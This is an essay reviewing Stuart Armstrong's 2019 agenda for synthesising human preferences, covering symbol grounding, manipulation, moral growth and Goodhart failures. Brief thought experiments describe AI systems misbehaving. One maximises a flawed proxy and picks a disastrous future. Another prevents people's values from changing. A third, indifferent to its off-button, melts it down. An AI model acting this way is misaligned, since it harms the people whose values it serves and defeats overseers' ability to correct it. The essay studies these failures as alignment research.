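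| Experimental tests of the synthesis | No write-up found | The same robot, with the arithmetic done by hand |

The search covered material up to December 2026: the agenda's page and comments, Armstrong's later posts and comments on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and Aligned AI's public papers. Other write-ups may exist in private notes or inside Aligned AI, which kept some of its methods secret.

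### Finding preferences in a person

In the agenda, Armstrong thought that combining partial preferences was fairly "robust and doable" and that defining them was the tricky part. He made progress on the definition. He first defined a partial preference as a comparison between two situations, revised the definition twice in 2019, and by April 2021 was defining it as a number attached to one feature and a range of background conditions. The later versions can express preferences that the first could not, but readers can't check whether any version corresponds to anything in a real mind.

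The agenda suggested some ways to identify a person's internal symbols. A much better brain scanner might one day show them directly. Until then, researchers could use moral psychology, because experiments on how people behave also reveal something about how they represent their choices. Researchers could also trust what people say about their preferences when they are likely to be honest. One of Armstrong's 2021 subprojects was to look for preferences in psychology papers, but no results from it turned up.

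Language models later offered another source of evidence. Armstrong still held that nobody can deduce goals from behaviour without normative assumptions, but he pointed out that these models have learned descriptions of such assumptions from human writing. In one example from the discussion, the chess champion Garry Kasparov wants to win when he plays a new algorithm in public for $700,000, but is probably not trying his hardest when he plays his young daughter at home for the same sum in Monopoly money. Both kinds of money are coloured paper, but an AI trained on a lot of human text has learned which kind people care about.

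Using a language model could save researchers from writing many of the assumptions by hand. It would help less in finding one person's partial preferences, because a language model mostly learns how people in general describe what they want. The agenda's goal was to find what a particular person, H, pictures when making a comparison, which H may never have put into words.

### The 2022 claim about symbol grounding

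Three months after he turned to model splintering, Armstrong returned to symbol grounding at length in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (Armstrong, 2020), posted on 23 November 2020. The researcher Andrew Critch commented that he was delighted to see someone concerned with existential risk writing about the subject. The only other comment on the Alignment Forum was Armstrong's reply thanking him.

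In a 2022 post, Armstrong argued that solving value extrapolation would also solve symbol grounding, at least in part. His example was again the AI trained on videos of happy people, whose reward could mean "make people happy" or "make videos of happy people". Armstrong thought the outcome could be good even if the AI never learned which its designers meant. If it keeps both as candidate rewards, with diminishing returns from each, it may fill the universe with videos, but it will also act to make people happy.

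Armstrong asked for a "suitable" diminishing return, and how the AI divides its resources depends heavily on which one is chosen. Suppose the AI has 100 units of resources, and each unit produces 1 unit of R1 if spent on people or 100 units of R2 if spent on videos. If the AI maximises the sum of the logarithms of the two rewards, it divides its resources equally. If it maximises the sum of their square roots, it spends about 1 unit on people and 99 on videos. With no diminishing returns, it spends everything on videos.

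A reader thought the argument worked only because there were two hypotheses. A realistic model of the world would contain exponentially many, and "happy humans" would get a tiny share of the probability. Another reader replied that "happy humans" would also have exponentially many variants, and that the AI needs only enough total probability on hypotheses that lead to human happiness. The first reader answered that this holds only if the extra details are irrelevant. For example, if 5 yes-or-no details must be right for a hypothesis to be good for people, 1 in 32 hypotheses will qualify by chance, however many irrelevant details the model adds, but if 20 must be right, only about 1 in a million will.

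The dispute therefore depends on how much an AI's knowledge of the world favours sensible hypotheses over random ones. Armstrong believed it favours them strongly, but he told Filan on AXRP that year that he had not proved it. Another commenter proposed building a preference for sensible hypotheses into the AI. The AI would treat a smile as evidence of a good state of mind, and would value the state of mind its model inferred. It would also favour explanations of its reward in which the happiness of other agents accounts for both the videos and their labels. This might work, but designers would have to give the AI a model of how people express emotion, which is part of what they wanted it to learn.

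One reader saw the post as an argument that symbol grounding doesn't matter much for alignment, rather than as a partial solution to the grounding problem. That seems fair, because an AI that values everything its symbols might plausibly refer to does not need to know what they do refer to. But this works only when the available resources can be divided among the possible referents, and Armstrong later accepted that compromise fails for directly opposed values.

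The post included no experiment, and Armstrong warned in a footnote that it greatly simplified what defining "happy" would take. The company's HappyFaces benchmark used a similar example, but both of its candidate meanings were visible in the picture. A test of symbol grounding would have to show that an AI could work out from pictures that its designers cared about the people outside the pictures.

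### Have language models solved it anyway?

Charlie Steiner, who wrote the fullest criticism of the agenda in 2019, considered a shortcut in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. An AI could learn a single model of the world from both sensory data and human-written text, and researchers could then pick out a concept in it by typing its name. Steiner said this would not solve symbol grounding well enough to bypass much of value learning.

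People later had the same argument about language models. One participant in a forum discussion worried that an AI might understand "ensure human flourishing" perfectly as text and still not mean what we do by "human" and "flourishing". Another expected this to be no problem for a capable model, because text reflects the world. People write "dogs are mammals" more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. The post *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) claims that ten years earlier nobody could convey to a computer both what our words mean and what we actually prefer, and that now we can.

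The optimists were largely right about everyday requests. Language models usually interpret ordinary words the way people mean them, which also supports Armstrong's 2019 view that a web of connotations is enough in ordinary life. But this ability mainly grounds the AI's own symbols. The agenda also required identifying which activity in H's brain stands for "I" or "rich", and a model doesn't learn that by learning to use English.

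Strange situations also remain a problem. In his 2026 theory of change, Armstrong described symbol-grounding failures as failures to extend an initial link between a symbol and an object. He asked whether anyone could define "human" or "suffering" for a world that contained imperfect copies of minds, or mixtures of people and language models. The existing text used to train a system contains a lot of speculation about such beings, but people have not agreed on what to call them. The unsolved part of symbol grounding is therefore now part of the problem of extending concepts.

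### Asking without manipulating, and extending the answers

The agenda separated an AI's incentive to manipulate people from the effect any question can have on the person hearing it. Armstrong and his co-authors dealt with the incentive in 2020. For the effect of questions, the agenda relied on one-step hypotheticals, but no one seems to have published a set of them or tested whether such short questions leave preferences unchanged.

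By 2026 Armstrong doubted that any formal definition could settle what counts as manipulation. He considered the apparently modest idea of relying on uncoerced feedback from someone with reliable information. An AI that points a gun at someone is plainly coercing them, but social and economic pressures also affect people's answers all the time, and sometimes we want an AI to apply pressure. For example, if a child really is about to die and there is no time to explain, the AI should tell the parent, even though that puts enormous pressure on them. But the AI must not have arranged the danger, or let it develop when it could have stepped in earlier.

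Deciding what information the AI should give is also hard. A list of the future positions of every atom would be accurate but useless, so the AI has to summarise, and a summary requires a judgement about what matters. Armstrong asked whether the summary should mention the suffering of insects, and whether that depends on whether the AI concludes that insects suffer. He thought "uncoerced feedback" was a meaningful idea but that nobody could define it formally for every situation. He also warned that our current values might not stop an AI that follows them from tricking us in some future circumstances, because we do not yet have criteria for what would count as a trick there.

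This makes the 2020 result less useful than it first appears. Designers can remove an AI's incentive to influence a process they have fully specified, but they may be unable to specify it without deciding what counts as influence. Armstrong also argued for regulating manipulation. In March 2023 he, Gorman and two co-authors wrote on OECD.AI, a policy site, that the European Union's AI Act needed to cover algorithms that "hack" people's preferences and change the person.

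Armstrong kept the hypotheticals in a different form. He told Filan in 2022 that human values consist of every person's judgements about every realistic, short situation that wouldn't break their brain. This information is enormous but finite, and closely resembles the millions of imagined answers that were to go into U_H. He thought that someone could probably extend those judgements safely to extreme situations, and that experiments would help more than theory in finding out how hard this would be.

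In its experiments with pictures and a video game, Aligned AI did not try to extend a moral preference, such as a dislike of mugging, to an unfamiliar world.

A reader of *Value generalisation 2*, another of the 2026 posts, asked how anyone could verify that an AI's actions met its moral goals. Armstrong answered that, given a good theory and algorithm, researchers could test, and to some extent prove, that an AI generalises human values at least as well as any human would. Known failures such as wireheading can be described, so designers could require the AI to avoid them. This is a reasonable target, but testing for it requires a way to score how well humans generalise their values. Armstrong had written in the same series that values have no ground truth. If people disagree about a new case, someone has to decide whose answer to measure the AI by.

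### Weights

To explain how comparisons could become numbers, Armstrong mentioned the blogger Jacob Falkovich, who had used a spreadsheet to find a life partner. Falkovich divided the goal into many smaller ones, compared possible partners two at a time on each, and turned the comparisons into scores. Armstrong wanted to do roughly the opposite, starting with many comparisons and using machine learning to work out which smaller goals they belonged to.

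For the problem of turning comparisons into scores, the least-energy rule has been written up and applied to the sorting robot. No one has published weights from a real person, so it is unclear whether the rule would give results the person would find acceptable.

In a late comment on *Combining individual preference utility functions*, a reader proposed a different way of putting utility functions on a common scale, based on how much each person would have at stake if a randomly chosen person could decide everything. Neither adding a threat (an option that is worse for everybody) nor duplicating every person would change anyone's influence. The reader acknowledged that the result can jump when the inputs change slightly. The proposal concerns combining different people's preferences, which the agenda left out, but one could use it for conflicts within one person. It would still not measure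 how strongly the person holds each preference.

### Identity and moral growth

Armstrong was not sure that identity preferences and meta-preferences would capture everything people mean by identity. He cited Nick Bostrom's scenario in which people gradually hand over their thinking to automated systems until nothing of themselves is left. Each step might satisfy their preferences at the time. The agenda's smooth minimum gave identity some protection against this, but his 2021 version had no such rule.

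Moral growth was harder. Many people want to go on becoming better, while U_H fixes their values at one moment. The agenda has several partial remedies:

- People can learn facts that change what they support. Someone may want to be an anarchist only if anarchism turns out to make people flourish.
- Society can improve without any individual's values changing, if it starts to count everyone's preferences about equally.
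- People can take on roles or make bargains. Someone might agree to become a little more anarchist in exchange for the Anarchist party moving towards their own views.

Armstrong considered two ways to allow for moral growth, but neither quite captured what people mean by it. The first was a slider that would make people gradually less selfish. He thought this would be a cheat, because people would already know the end point and would only be taking longer to reach it. The second was to let values change freely within set limits. But people whose values change give up some of what they wanted before, so an efficient AI would tend to prevent the change unless something in the synthesised utility function, U_H, rewarded it. He concluded that the synthesis itself would have to include a desire for continued moral learning. His 2021 version leaves room for such a desire but doesn't explain how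 to tell moral growth from value drift.

Mai, Kaczér and colleagues take a different approach in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, which sketches a system for values that change over time. They would train a very capable model to break a large task into pieces that people can still guide. People could then apply their current values to each piece without having to fix those values in advance. The plan depends on the hypothesis that if the solutions to the pieces are aligned, the complete solution will be too. Mai and colleagues call for researchers to measure how far this is true.

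Such a system could follow people's values as they changed, but the agenda's question was which changes to welcome. An AI that followed people through Armstrong's sequence of ever-growing compassion could end up removing the humans even though they had guided it at every step. Armstrong's 2026 argument also counts against the hypothesis. He claims that alignment probably cannot be divided into simpler problems, because new situations and powerful AI mix together values that had seemed separate.

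### Preferences that refer to themselves, or refuse the answer

The agenda excludes meta-preferences that refer to themselves, such as "all simple meta-preferences should be penalised", which is itself a simple meta-preference. Armstrong thought methods for reasoning under logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows) could probably solve the purely logical paradoxes.

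Some self-referential meta-preferences look manageable. Suppose a meta-preference starts with a weight of 1 and lowers the weight of every simple meta-preference, including itself, by half its own final weight w. Then w = 1 − w/2, so w is 2/3 and the procedure can stop there. But if it raises every simple meta-preference by its full final weight, then w = 1 + w, which has no solution, and the weight grows without limit. Armstrong's rule that each meta-preference may refer only to those below it avoids both cases, but it also excludes some views that people hold. Nobody appears to have worked out which common meta-preferences settle on a stable weight and which grow without limit.

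Later versions of the agenda don't solve the problem of self-referential meta-preferences. In *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, his five-statement version of November 2019, Armstrong wrote only that researchers would have to deal "somehow" with people's meta-preferences. The 2021 algorithm turns them into ordinary preferences about the AI's reward function, but the self-reference remains because that function would now score itself.

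Armstrong was more worried about the practical version, in which an AI tells someone what they really want and the person says "no!" He compared this objection to preferences about how we achieve something, such as winning a game with a clever move. The person may have no complaint about the result and still dislike having a machine impose it. He credited Tim Genewein with suggesting that the AI produce a first version of U_H and then refine it with the person. I found no trial of this approach.

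The 2026 proposal partly avoids the problem. Armstrong describes an assistant that acts until it is unsure, asks a well-phrased question and learns from the answer. It would never have to present anyone with a complete account of their values. People already accept this sort of help from human assistants. But as the AI asks fewer questions, it makes more decisions about the person's life using its own account of what they want, and they have fewer chances to object.

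### Maximising an approximation

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people or machines aim at it. It threatens V_H, the approximation of U_H that a real AI would maximise. In the agenda, Armstrong mentioned arguments that an AI could avoid the problem by taking proper account of its uncertainty, and acknowledged that others disputed them. His own reason for optimism was that a clever AI would notice any disaster that people could recognise.

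An approximation with a small average error can still be unsafe to maximise. Suppose V_H is within 1 point of U_H for a million familiar futures, the best of which scores 90. V_H gives one strange future a score of 100, but U_H gives it −50. The average error is small, but an AI that simply maximises V_H will choose the strange future.

Armstrong himself wrote in 2026 that an optimising AI will search the "weird edges" of its goals, where a high score is least likely to mean a good result. He said Goodhart failures happen when it is no longer true that "the proxy V is a reasonable approximation of the true utility U". His notation is almost the same as the agenda's, though he did not refer to it. In 2019 he had presented the quality of the approximation as one of the less worrying parts of the agenda, but in 2026 he expected approximations to fail unless the AI could also generalise values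 well. This was not exactly a reversal, because the 2019 argument concerned an AI that keeps using its intelligence to correct V_H.

His remedy still relies partly on caution. In a comment on the EA Forum, Armstrong wrote that an AI that knows value is fragile will act much more cautiously, which changes how the extrapolation proceeds. That would help in the example if the AI recognised that the future was strange. His comment gave no rule for how cautious the AI should be.

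The agenda also proposed running the whole synthesis in complicated toy environments, to see whether U_H came out as researchers expected and perhaps to discover new requirements. The sorting robot is the closest anyone has publicly come to such a test. None of Aligned AI's experiments started from a person's conflicting preferences and produced a utility function.

### Was a utility function the wrong target?

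Some of these gaps may not be worth filling if a utility function is the wrong way to represent what someone values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* challenges three assumptions common among AI researchers: that people roughly maximise expected utility, that utility or reward functions can represent their preferences, and that preferences adequately represent their values.

Armstrong did not hold the first assumption, since he wrote in 2017 about people who fall short of their own goals in unknown ways. He also did not think that people already have utility functions. The paper's emphasis on how people construct preferences fits his view that U_H is something to build. The third challenge is a bigger problem for him. His procedure starts from preferences and does not treat moral ones differently unless the person does. If people construct their preferences from deeper values as they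 go along, collecting the preferences may miss the reasons behind them. Meta-preferences would recover some of those reasons, but only the ones that people can express as preferences.

The paper also examines expected utility theory as a standard of rationality, which matters more for the agenda. Armstrong chose a utility function mainly for stability. If a rational agent can leave some comparisons unsettled and still avoid exploitation, its preferences could be stable without forming a utility function. Armstrong would then lose his main reason for insisting on one, although he could still choose one for convenience.

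So the paper weakens the case for U_H without showing that an adequate U_H is impossible. Most of the open problems remain. The weights and the scale would matter less for an AI that used some other representation, but it would still have to ground its symbols, avoid manipulating people and extend their values to new situations.

By 2026 Armstrong had also set a more modest goal, writing that an AI assistant mostly needs the ethics of its role: it should not defraud or deceive anyone, and should follow the law, serve the person it works for, and ask when unsure. People with different moral theories largely agree on these norms, and an assistant could follow them without anyone computing U_H.

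### The search for a retrospective

Armstrong had promised a version 1 that would take account of readers' criticism. LessWrong's *Research Agendas* page still lists version 0.9, and no version 1 could be found. An agenda on human values with "v1" in its title is by another researcher. Armstrong wrote on the agenda's page that he periodically edited it to link to newer ideas. In April 2026 the page had no notice that anything had replaced it.

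Armstrong does sometimes mark his posts as out of date. His technical post of August 2020 on refining models now opens with a note that a later post has mostly superseded it, and he marked an early definition of partial preferences as obsolete. Because he uses such notices elsewhere, the lack of one on the agenda is slightly informative. He may still have thought the agenda was broadly right, or there may have been no single post that replaced it.

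In LessWrong's 2019 Review, members nominated posts from that year that they had found useful, reviewed them and then voted. According to a comment on the *2019 Review* results, a post needed two nominations and a review to reach the vote. The agenda is not among the 28 entries in the AI Alignment Forum's *Nominated Posts for the 2019 Review*, four of which have a single nomination. According to Arnold and Habryka (2021), in *2019 Review*, 88 people voted on 116 posts, and the agenda is not in the top 15.

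This is weak evidence of the agenda's quality, since some voters explained that they had left many alignment posts unscored because judging them took too much work. But the agenda did miss the detailed reviews that other posts received, some of them from the posts' own authors. When the agenda first appeared, the moderators curated it, and a survey of the year's research for donors called it very interesting and recommended reading it together with Steiner's reply. Work that directly continues the agenda is much harder to find.

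Armstrong came closest to a retrospective in the 2026 theory of change, where he looked back at methods that treat alignment as a set of separate problems. He had worked on several of them, including AIs that only answer questions, AIs with low impact, and AIs that are indifferent to being switched off. He judged that they "kind of work" but are very limited. An AI that is indifferent to its off-button won't resist someone who presses it, but might melt the button down to make a commemorative coin. He did not list preference synthesis among these methods.

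In the same post he wrote that formal plans for alignment are often the sloppiest, because their proofs hold only as long as the formal terms keep their meaning in the world, and that "the rigour is an illusion". This view may help explain why he never carried out his 2019 plan to make the agenda rigorous, but he did not connect the two.

### Does a draft need a closing report?

The agenda was a first public draft on a forum that encourages drafts. Armstrong explained in *Combining individual preference utility functions* that he was writing many small posts to link to from the main document, and he described most of them as hints at a solution. If researchers had to report back on every such post, they would publish fewer of them, and readers would lose ideas that might be useful. Someone who has found a better question also has good reason to work on it instead.

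Armstrong invited people to pursue the agenda "over the long-term", but a newcomer who took it up in 2026 would not know whether he had tried to extract partial preferences from a person and failed, or had never tried. So they could not tell whether to look for an obstacle or simply begin. They might also spend months on the rules for identity preferences before finding that he had dropped most of them in 2021. A short note on the agenda's page would prevent this, and would take far less work than a version 1.

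Armstrong seems to accept the principle for his new project. In his 2026 plan, he lists ruling out "a seemingly promising approach" as one of the benefits of failure. He also writes that the project could fail if value generalisation breaks up into separate problems with little to connect them.
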